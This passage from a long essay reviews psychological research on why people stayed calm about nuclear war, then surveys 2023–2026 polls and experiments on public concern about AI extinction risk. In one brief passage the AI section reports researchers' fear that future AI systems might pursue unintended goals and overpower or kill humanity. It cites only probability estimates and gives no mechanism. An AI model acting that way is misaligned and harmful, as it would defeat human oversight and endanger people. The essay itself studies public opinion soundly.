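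The experiment cannot separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice, because participants who saw the single-trip figures also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the others read that wearing them was "quite important". The researchers also measured only what people expected to do, and they warned that the effect might fade after more safe trips. Most American drivers did not wear belts until state laws, the first of them passed in 1984, required them to.

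An annual war risk of 1% is about one in 36,000 a day. Someone who thought only about today could dismiss it as easily as a driver dismisses the risk of the next trip. This explains the calm of people who had never thought about the risk over a lifetime. It fits the Pittsburgh respondents less well, because they put their lifetime risk at one in three but were no more worried after estimating it. Drivers who saw their lifetime risk could also take an easy and effective precaution, while most people thought nothing comparable would protect them from a nuclear war.

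### Risks that people read about and risks that they live with

Pollsters asked people to put the risk of war into words or numbers, but the same people had also lived through years in which no war came. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between deciding from a description of a risk, as people do when they read a drug-package insert, and deciding from experience, as they do when they cross a busy street with only their own past crossings to go by.

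How people learn about a small risk can reverse their choices. In a related experiment that Weber reports, people chose between a deck in which every card paid $9 and a deck in which nine cards in ten paid $10 and the tenth paid nothing. When a chart showed them these odds, 72% chose the safe deck. Among other participants, who had no chart but could draw as many sample cards as they liked, only 24% chose it. The small chance of getting nothing worried people much more when they read about it than when they had to learn the odds by drawing cards.

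Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose 100 people live in different valleys for 20 years, and each valley has a 1% chance of a flood every year. About 82 of them will never see a flood, because 0.99^20 is 0.82. If they judge only by experience, those 82 will put the risk at zero, and most of the other 18 will put it at one year in 20, five times too high. The average of all 100 estimates will be about right, but most people will underestimate the risk. Some researchers think such gaps in experience explain the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for such gaps.

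Weber adds that recent experience counts for more than old experience. A common model of learning works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest outcome − old estimate)

Suppose someone updates her sense of danger every month with a = 0.2, counting a crisis month as 1 and a quiet month as 0. If she starts from zero, her estimate jumps to 20% in the month of a crisis. It falls to 5% after six quiet months and to 1.4% after twelve. If crises actually occur in 2% of months, her estimate is far too high just after the crisis and too low within a year.

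Weber uses these ideas to explain why climate scientists were more alarmed than the public. In 2006 most people in rich countries had experienced little harm they could trace to a warming climate, while some scientists had watched Arctic ice retreat. Her example of the reverse situation is a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Some parents read this figure and refuse the vaccine. A doctor who has vaccinated a thousand children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure, and recommends the vaccine.

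Nuclear war is a more extreme case than floods or vaccines. Floods strike some valleys and spare others, so a few people learn about the danger and can warn the rest. No American had lived through a nuclear attack on the United States, so they all had the same reassuring experience, whether the true annual risk was 0.1% or 3%. This is a good explanation of how a person could give a pollster a grim estimate and still feel safe, since the feeling came from experience and the estimate came from elsewhere.

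### Near misses

Crises could have partly substituted for experience of war, but people may learn the wrong lesson from a disaster they escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people who worked for NASA to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a fault ruined it, and in a third the same fault occurred but luck saved the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

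In a second set of experiments, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive. The participants already knew the odds of damage, so they did not need to infer them from the rover's survival. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss makes a danger feel less risky, even when the calculated risk is unchanged.

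The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people prepared less for a hurricane if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened.

People could interpret the Cuban crisis of October 1962 either way. In the NORC interviews, more people thought it had made war less likely than thought it had made war more likely. Those who thought war was less likely may have grown bolder, or may have reasoned that two frightened leaders would be more careful in future. The public did not know about the other famous near misses, so those could not have made people bolder. They are more likely to have affected officials, who knew about false alarms that had come to nothing.

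### Why fear faded after a crisis

Delay cannot explain why expectations of war rose and fell as quickly as Mueller found. A person who cares little about the future will care just as little during a crisis as six months later, unless the crisis makes her think war would come sooner. Construal level theory could at best explain these swings through changes in how likely war seemed, but its effect on perceived likelihood is the hardest to find.

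The idea that people ignore small chances until something draws their attention fits better. A crisis would make people notice the danger, and they would ignore it again as other concerns returned. Recency fits best, because it predicts both the sudden rise and the gradual fall. Mueller's figures support it, since news from the last few months predicted people's answers better than news from the whole last year. However, people were learning from newspapers rather than from war itself, so the laboratory results apply only by analogy.

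Near misses seem to have contributed less. Slightly more Americans expected a world war within five years in April 1963, after the Cuban crisis, than in August 1959, an earlier quiet period. If each escape had made people bolder, the share should have been lower after the crisis.

Another habit may have helped keep concern low after the test ban treaty that summer. Weber found that farmers who worried about climate change tended to take one precaution, such as irrigating their fields, and then stop, as if the first step had relieved their worry. People who had campaigned against nuclear tests may have felt the same relief when their governments signed the treaty. This is a guess, because the farmers stopped after taking a step themselves rather than after a government took one.

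It is hard to show that people forgot too quickly, because a sensible person would also have been less afraid once a crisis was over. The best clue is that Gallup asked about the next five years. When a crisis ends, someone who thinks that crises recur should become much calmer about the coming month but only a little calmer about the next five years. Yet the share expecting a world war within five years more than halved between the Berlin crisis of 1961 and April 1963. A fall that large suggests that many people judged the whole five years by the latest news, unless they had good reason to think that Kennedy and Khrushchev would never let another crisis happen.

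## Experiments on images, feeling and large numbers

Someone who judges the next five years by the latest news is using what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic in 1973. People who use it think an event is likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. This usually works, because common events leave more examples in memory than rare ones, but a vivid film or last month's headlines can make a rare event just as easy to recall.

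### Imagining a war

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event could alone change how likely it seemed. Before the 1976 presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would play in a major bowl game, though they did not predict a better record. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the outcome as well made no difference.

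Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if people find it hard to picture. In a later experiment, students tried to imagine catching an invented disease. This made them think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

Availability could make people either overestimate or underestimate the risk of nuclear war. Andrew Quist, in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, summarises the journalist Bryan Walsh's argument that people ignore threats to human survival because they have no experience of one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about risks from AI, argues that people treat the small disasters they have lived through as an upper limit, as when they build on a flood plain that hasn't flooded recently. But Americans had also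 seen many pictures of mushroom clouds, and this familiar image should have made nuclear war seem more likely. Neither writer tested which effect was stronger.

The psychologist Scott Plous came closer to a test in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, which describes surveys he gave to more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. He asked some whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%, and others whether it was greater or less than 90%. Then he asked everyone for their best estimate. People who saw 1% first gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and those who saw 90% gave higher ones. How much they knew or cared about nuclear war made little difference to this effect. Psychologists call it anchoring, and it has held up very well in large replications.

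In the same textbook, Plous reports that he asked some people to imagine a nuclear war vividly, or to think through the events most likely to cause one. Neither exercise significantly changed their estimates of how likely a nuclear war was. Carroll's effect may not have appeared because people resist such a terrible conclusion, or because they had all imagined a nuclear war before.

A specific story may make nuclear war seem more likely. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, credits Plous with finding that people thought a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war in general. That is impossible, because nuclear war in general includes any that follows such a conflict.

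These results weaken the case that people discounted the risk. Fiske's puzzle is that people put the chance of war at one in three but worried little about it. If an arbitrary number in the previous question can change their estimates, they may have made those estimates up on the spot to answer the interviewer. Their lack of worry would then not have conflicted with any settled belief about the chance of war.

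### Judging a risk by how it feels

People also judge risks by their feelings, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call the affect heuristic. In a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others, students read about technologies, including nuclear power. Those who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to judge it safer, although the text did not mention its risks. They seem to have formed a general liking for the technology and used that to judge its safety. A larger replication in 2022 supported the finding.

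The affect heuristic alone does not explain why people stayed calm during the Cold War. If people judged the chance of war by how frightened they felt, calm people should have given low estimates, but the Pittsburgh respondents seldom worried and still put the chance at one in three.

A related theory fits them better. In "Risk as Feelings" (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two colleagues argued that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their judgment of it, because judgment takes some account of probability, while fear depends more on how vividly they imagine the event and how close it seems. A nervous flyer knows that the drive to the airport is more dangerous, but feels afraid only on the plane. A citizen who thinks of nuclear war as "utter destruction", without picturing when it would happen or who would die, could be in the opposite position and believe the danger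 is real without feeling afraid.

This explanation doesn't assume that people have buried their fear, and it predicts that concrete images will make them more worried. The two films about nuclear attack did make some viewers more anxious. But the theory can become circular if researchers treat a lack of fear as evidence that an image wasn't vivid, so they have to measure vividness and fear separately.

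### Activists' images

In their 1983 Pittsburgh survey, Susan Fiske, Felicia Pratto and Mark Pavelchak asked people to describe what came to mind about nuclear war, then counted the concrete and abstract details. Antinuclear activists gave more concrete answers, describing dismembered bodies, people screaming and miles of rubble. Campaigners who described what a bomb would do to the listener's own town evidently hoped such images would move people to act.

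Fiske thinks activism may also make people's images of nuclear war more concrete. Activists think about nuclear war far more than other people do, which probably makes their images more detailed. They also read pamphlets and attend talks that describe burned bodies in detail. Someone who joined because a friend asked her to might have had only a vague picture of nuclear war until she had attended a few meetings. Believing that they can make a difference could also lead people both to join and to feel able to look closely at what a war would do. The link between activism and concrete images is itself uncertain, because another study that Fiske cites suggests that abstract images may be associated with activism too.

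To find out whether concrete images cause activism, researchers would have to show the images to a random half of a group and count how many people in each half joined a campaign. *The Day After* was a rough version of this experiment, without random assignment, and it produced no new movement. Concrete images may help recruit people who already think they can make a difference, but they are not enough for most others.

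Activists' estimates of the risk are also hard to interpret. Activists often imagine nuclear war, which should make it seem more likely if Carroll is right, but they also believe their work can prevent it. They gave higher estimates than other people in two of the studies Fiske reviewed, but not in the Pittsburgh survey.

### Dreaded when mentioned

Other research seems to contradict the idea that people had little feeling about nuclear war. In the late 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate lists of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how new, controllable and dreaded they were. People who thought a hazard was uncontrollable also tended to call it catastrophic, fatal and dreadful, so the researchers combined these qualities into a single measure of "dread". In a study of 81 hazards that Slovic described in 1987, nuclear weapons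 and nuclear power scored highest on this measure.

The question about dread used a single scale, running from risks that people had learned to live with and could think about reasonably calmly to risks that they greatly dreaded at a gut level. Fiske's friend with cancer belongs at both ends, since she is frightened when someone asks and calm for most of the week.

Most people know this combination from ordinary life. Parents dread the death of a child more than almost anything, and would say so on a questionnaire, but many go for days without thinking about it. Dread ratings measure how strongly people react to a danger when a list of hazards brings it to mind. How much they worry in a month also depends on how often something reminds them of it. According to Fiske, experiments on attention have found that dwelling on an issue makes people's existing feelings about it more extreme, so a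 pollster's question could produce some of the fear it records.

Reminders of a hazard affect the precautions people take as well as the answers they give in experiments. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein note in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that people buy more earthquake insurance after a quake and less as the memory fades. They also warn that merely discussing a rare hazard can make it seem more dangerous.

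The theory of psychic numbing is also consistent with people feeling strong dread but worrying little from day to day. Dread ratings cannot show which account is right, because they measure only how people react once someone else raises the subject.

### When more deaths add less concern

Psychophysical numbing, unlike Lifton's psychic numbing, is a pattern in how people respond to numbers. A candle brightens a dark room noticeably but makes little difference in a bright one, and one more death seems to add less to a large disaster than to a small one. A simple version of the idea makes concern depend on the number of deaths, N, like this:

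concern = N^b, with b between 0 and 1

If b is 0.5, a war that kills 100 million people causes ten times as much concern as a war that kills one million, when it should cause a hundred times as much if every life counts equally.

David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues tested the idea in 1997. Participants judged programmes that would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees and save 4,500 lives. They valued the same 4,500 lives more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another study, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant.

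| People at risk from the disease | Lives the institute had to save (median) | Share of those at risk | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | $1,111 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | $100 |

Participants required the institute that worked on the more common disease to save about eleven times as many lives. Some may have sensibly expected that, if a disease threatens 290,000 people, a funder could find another institute that would save far more than 9,000 of them for the same money. But this doesn't explain the refugee camp result, because there participants judged only how much good the water would do.

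Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online, using a story that the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had devised. In the story, the United States is winning a ground war against Iran but will lose more soldiers if it continues. It could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing either 100,000 or two million civilians. In most versions the bomb saves all the soldiers who would otherwise die, and their number varies from 100 to 40,000.

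One comparison in this study tests numbing directly. In one version the bomb reduces American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another from 20,000 to 12,000. Both save 8,000 soldiers, but with b at 0.5 the second reduction would feel only about a third as valuable as the first. As Slovic and colleagues predicted, fewer people supported the bomb in the second case. Participants may also have reasoned that a bomb that left 12,000 Americans to die had not ended the war.

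Sagan and Valentino's original 2017 study found that the number of foreign deaths could have little effect on support for using the bomb. In its scenario, the bomb would save 20,000 American soldiers. About 56% of Americans preferred using it when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48% still did when it would kill two million. Hostility to the enemy could also make the number of deaths matter less. In the 2026 study, people with punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were more willing to use the bomb.

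Near the end of the new survey, participants could choose the ground war, the smaller bomb or the larger bomb. Slovic and colleagues argue that the larger bomb made the smaller one look like a lesser evil. People who had already rejected the smaller bomb were inconsistent if they now chose it, because adding the larger bomb gave them no new reason to use the smaller one. But people who had been offered only the larger bomb could reject it and accept the smaller one without contradicting themselves.

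These experiments are about using nuclear weapons on other people. They help explain how someone could support a strike that would kill two million strangers, but not how she could be calm about her own death, which is a single life and so should not numb her. In the formula, concern also keeps growing with the number of deaths, so nuclear war should still worry people more than any smaller disaster.

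### One victim and many

Slovic and others sometimes make the stronger claim that concern can shrink as the number of victims grows. Quist uses it to explain why people neglect threats to human survival. The claim rests partly on the identifiable-victim effect, the finding that people give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry Africans.

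This effect has not held up well. A 2016 review of earlier studies found it was very small on average. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They used hypothetical donations instead of the real money used in the original, so their result doesn't prove the original was false. But the evidence no longer supports explaining the neglect of nuclear war by assuming that one victim reliably moves people more than a million victims do.

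### Is extinction uniquely bad?

People might also neglect the worst possible nuclear war if they think it only slightly worse than a very bad one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit disagreed, because only the war that kills everyone would rule out everything humanity might go on to do.

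Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 1,000 Americans a similar question in 2019. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and the 99% with 80%, and told participants that humanity would recover from the smaller disaster. They counted people as finding extinction uniquely bad if those people saw the greater difference between 80% and 100% of people dying.

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
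|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% |
| It leaves people unable to have children, but kills nobody | 47% |
| It kills people, and participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| It kills people, and participants learn that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future | 77% |

When people imagined the catastrophe killing human beings, most focused on the deaths. By that measure their answer was correct, because killing 80% of humanity takes four times as many lives as killing the remaining 20%. Many more people saw extinction as a separate loss when the question directed their attention away from the immediate victims or towards the future.

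So the majority had not made a numerical mistake, and they did not think extinction was unimportant. Their answers could help explain why few people campaign for future generations. They are much weaker evidence about whether an American in 1983 worried enough about a war that would kill her and her family, since that war would have been a catastrophe for her whether or not anyone survived elsewhere.

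### Choosing the reason that is easiest to defend

People's choices sometimes contradict the values they state. In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked Israelis about two road-safety programmes. The first would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths a year, and the second would cost $12 million and leave 570. Two-thirds of participants chose the first programme. Other participants saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the first programme.

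The researchers called this the prominence effect. When people have to choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on whatever seems most important, because that choice is easiest to justify. "I saved more lives" sounds better than an explanation of a trade-off between deaths and dollars. Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins found the effect again in 1993.

Slovic later argued that national security plays this role in foreign policy. A president may sincerely value foreign lives but find it much easier to defend a decision that protects his own citizens. McDermott applies the argument to nuclear weapons. She thinks leaders and voters can justify enormous violence if they see it as protecting the population, and that the wish to retaliate may take over before anyone considers the full consequences. She also thinks leaders can win support for such violence by presenting an enemy as an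 unfamiliar and dreadful threat.

Her argument is plausible, but she reports no new experiment. In the road-safety study, the easily defended goal was saving lives, but in Slovic's theory of foreign policy it is security, which can take priority over saving lives. Unless researchers say in advance which goal will take priority, they can explain any decision afterwards. A leader who fears starting a nuclear war could also defend restraint as the safest course for his own country, as Kennedy did after the U-2 was shot down.

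McDermott is particularly worried about autocrats, who face few limits on their power. But she traces the prominence effect to the need to justify decisions, and an autocrat has fewer people to answer to. He may still want to justify his decisions to himself, but by her account this bias could be weaker in him than in an elected president. Overconfidence is a better reason for her concern. In simulated war games she cites, players who overestimated their chances of winning were more likely to attack.

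### Optimism, limited worry and fear of death

Unrealistic optimism is another possible reason for calm. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of good and bad events with their classmates' chances. On average they thought they were less likely than others to suffer the bad ones. Researchers have repeated this finding many times, but Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that realistic people could produce it too. If one student in ten will get a disease, and everyone knows who is at risk, nine out of ten can correctly say that their risk is below average.

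This kind of optimism has little to do with nuclear war. A student can hope to avoid a heart attack even if his classmate has one, but a war would threaten them both, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. They may still have been too optimistic about avoiding war, but Weinstein's comparison between people cannot test that.

People may also have a limited capacity for worry, so that worrying more about one problem makes them worry less about another. Weber's findings on Argentine farmers seemed to fit this "finite pool of worry", but studies during the COVID-19 pandemic mostly did not. British people interviewed in 2019 were about as concerned about climate change when interviewed again in June 2020. In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to the climate, but that people who worried more about one tended to worry more about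 the other.

If the same was true in the 1960s, the Vietnam War could have pushed nuclear war out of the news and off people's lists of urgent problems without reducing the fear they reported when asked about it. The polls cannot confirm this because Gallup's question allowed only two or three answers, so a new problem had to displace an old one even if nobody worried less about the old one.

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, is closer to Lifton's ideas. According to the theory, reminders of death make people cling to their nation, religion or other beliefs that give life a lasting meaning. In a typical experiment, students who have written about their own death judge a critic of their country more harshly than students who have written about something else.

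Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, repeated one of these experiments at 21 laboratories with about 2,000 people and found almost no effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested too few people, but a later reanalysis that tried many ways of handling the data still found evidence against the effect. The rise in support for Reagan after *The Day After* looks like what the theory predicts, but it could have come from his officials' efforts to answer the film.

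### Which of these apply to nuclear war?

| Mechanism | Evidence from other subjects | Evidence on nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Good | Mixed. Vivid imagining did not change Plous's respondents' estimates |
| Anchoring | Very good | Strong. Arbitrary numbers changed people's estimates |
| Affect heuristic | Good | Tested on nuclear power |
| Fear that follows vividness more than probability | Good | Indirect, from films |
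| Psychophysical numbing | Fairly good | Tested on support for nuclear strikes |
| Identifiable-victim effect | Weak since the replication | None |
| Prominence effect | Good | Argued by Slovic and McDermott but not tested |
| Unrealistic optimism | Common, but partly a statistical artefact | Little relevance to a shared danger |
| Finite pool of worry | Good for attention, poor for worry | Fits the Vietnam years |
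| Terror management | Poor since Many Labs 4 | No clear evidence |

Anchoring and psychophysical numbing are the two mechanisms that researchers have tested most directly on nuclear war. Anchoring shows how unsteady people's estimates were, and numbing helps to explain how they could accept the deaths of foreigners, but neither is about everyday worry. The best explanation of people's calm is that fear depends on attention and vivid images. This fits the high dread ratings, the effects of the films and the low level of worry at other times. However, nobody seems to have tested it on nuclear war by giving a random half of a group concrete images and asking everyone a month later how often they had worried.

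## What surveys and experiments show about public concern over AI

Some AI researchers fear that future AI systems will become far more capable than people, pursue goals that nobody intended, and kill or permanently overpower humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The median estimate in Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligent system with present methods. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions each step of the argument for that conclusion.

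### Beliefs about extinction

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In a mid-September poll of 2,064 American adults by the research firm Public First for Politico, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

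Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds these answers up to 63% and reports little difference between the parties, although the total was 72% on the left and 61% on the right. The 63% is hard to interpret because "moderate" may mean a 2% chance of extinction to one person and 30% to another. Unlike the Pittsburgh estimate for nuclear war, these answers do not convert into an annual risk.

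AI looks less threatening when people compare it with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 American citizens choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). Across the Western countries that YouGov surveyed, 53% to 65% chose nuclear war and 9% to 16% chose AI. This result doesn't contradict the 27%, because someone could think AI quite likely to end humanity and still think three other causes more likely. But it suggests that few people then saw AI as the main threat to human survival.

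### How concerned people are

Since 2023 YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first figure comes from YouGov, the second from YouGov (2023), the third from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and the last from YouGov (2026). Concern fell and then recovered, and YouGov noted that it was already rising during 2025. Although AI systems improved greatly over these three years, Americans ended the period no more concerned about extinction than they began it. The first poll may have been taken at an unusual time, shortly after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development.

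People who say they are "concerned" may mean that they think extinction is likely or that the thought of it upsets them. Someone who thinks it very unlikely may still say she is concerned because it would be so terrible, and someone who thinks it fairly likely may not be upset about it. Like the dread ratings for nuclear weapons, the question also doesn't measure how often people worry when nobody has raised the subject.

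More people are concerned about nearer harms than about human extinction. In the spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing human jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about human extinction.

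People also expect AI to affect society more than it affects them. In the spring survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. That 19% is smaller than the 27% of voters who told The Argument two months later that extinction was likely. The two polls questioned different people, but anyone who expected extinction in their lifetime should also have expected AI to affect their own life a lot. Some of those who called extinction likely may have expected it after their own deaths, in which case they could be calm without discounting any risk to themselves. Others may never have connected extinction with their own lives.

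### Where AI ranks among other problems

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. The poll improves on most Cold War surveys by reporting beliefs and priorities for the same people. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of the whole sample) left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% of the sample both thought extinction likely and made AI a priority. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, and about one in eighteen of the other voters also made AI a priority. The published percentages are rounded, so the two groups may not differ at all. Believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have hardly affected whether people considered it a leading political issue.

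The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because each voter could choose only two issues. A father who is afraid of AI may still choose the cost of living and health care because he has to pay for both this month, or because he knows which candidate he trusts on them. AI was also competing with other widespread concerns. In April 2026, 74% of Americans called the role of money in politics a very big problem and 73% said the same of the cost of health care, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026).

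People can express much more concern when they don't have to choose between dangers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The gap between this figure and 6% comes partly from the questions. Respondents can say they are concerned about any number of dangers, but when asked for the top two, they have to leave the rest out.

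Open questions are a stricter test of what is on people's minds, because they don't mention AI. In 2025 Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing their country. AI was not among the leading answers worldwide. On average 23% named the economy, more than twice as many as named work, politics or security, the next most common answers, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of people in the United States named politics and government, and that younger people were especially likely to name economic problems. As with nuclear war, though, this kind of question favours present troubles.

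### What people do about it

Most Americans want governments to restrain AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation, and in September 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Fiske would class these preferences as feelings, not actions. Most supporters of a nuclear freeze had done nothing to bring one about.

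Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They work in communications and propose a different kind of message, so they have some interest in this conclusion, and they wrote before the incidents of 2026. But the activity visible by then supports their argument, since most of it involved few people or took little effort. A few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025. The following month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, but signing online takes less effort than travelling to New York for the freeze rally of 1982.

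Voting takes less effort than campaigning, but the 6% figure suggests that few Americans would choose a candidate mainly because of AI. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that voters' top priorities just before the November 2026 midterm elections were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. AI could still decide the votes of some people who care more about other issues.

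In September 2026, the British polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four UK adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that most of those who had changed their use had cut back rather than stopped.

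People may attribute to the warnings decisions they had already made. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April, months before the September warnings, and found that 48% would rather avoid technologies based on AI and 41% were afraid of it. Anyone who was already using AI less could easily give the latest news as the reason. Using a chatbot less also does little to protect anyone from a dangerous system that a company is training elsewhere, so as a response to extinction risk it is closer to a private protest than to building a shelter.

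### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased loan decisions. If people had a fixed amount of concern about AI, worrying more about extinction would make them worry less about present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they had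 read.

In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes gives the total sample as 10,800 and contrasts current threats with "sci-fi doom". The commentator quoting her objects to that phrase, but points out that any bias it reveals would have made her less inclined to conclude that the extinction warnings don't distract people from current threats. A sample this large could also have detected quite a small drop in concern. The result agrees with the studies of worry during the pandemic, and with a September 2026 survey described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), in which people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

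The experiments don't rule out the possibility that attention to extinction distracts institutions from other harms of AI. A participant can express great concern about both bias and extinction, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the evidence about individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The Vietnam War similarly drew attention away from the movement against nuclear weapons.

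*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for such displacement in public debate and policy and finds little. Attention to present harms did not fall as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases it grew. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because attention to AI as a whole was growing, and attention to present harms such as bias might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

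### Near and distant harms

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction is a poor subject for campaigns because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Their advice fits the polls, but the test does not isolate the effect of distance. Messages about job loss and extinction differ in how soon the harm would come, but also in how likely it seems and whether the reader knows someone who has suffered it. To isolate timing, an experimenter could describe the same AI disaster to everyone and change only the date. The theory of psychological distance has done poorly in large replications, so it would be unwise to assume that an earlier date would raise concern.

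The person giving a warning can matter as much as its content. Engagious (2026), a research firm that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet respondents supported all six safety policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They may have wanted a "kill switch" for AI as a precaution, without expecting a catastrophe.

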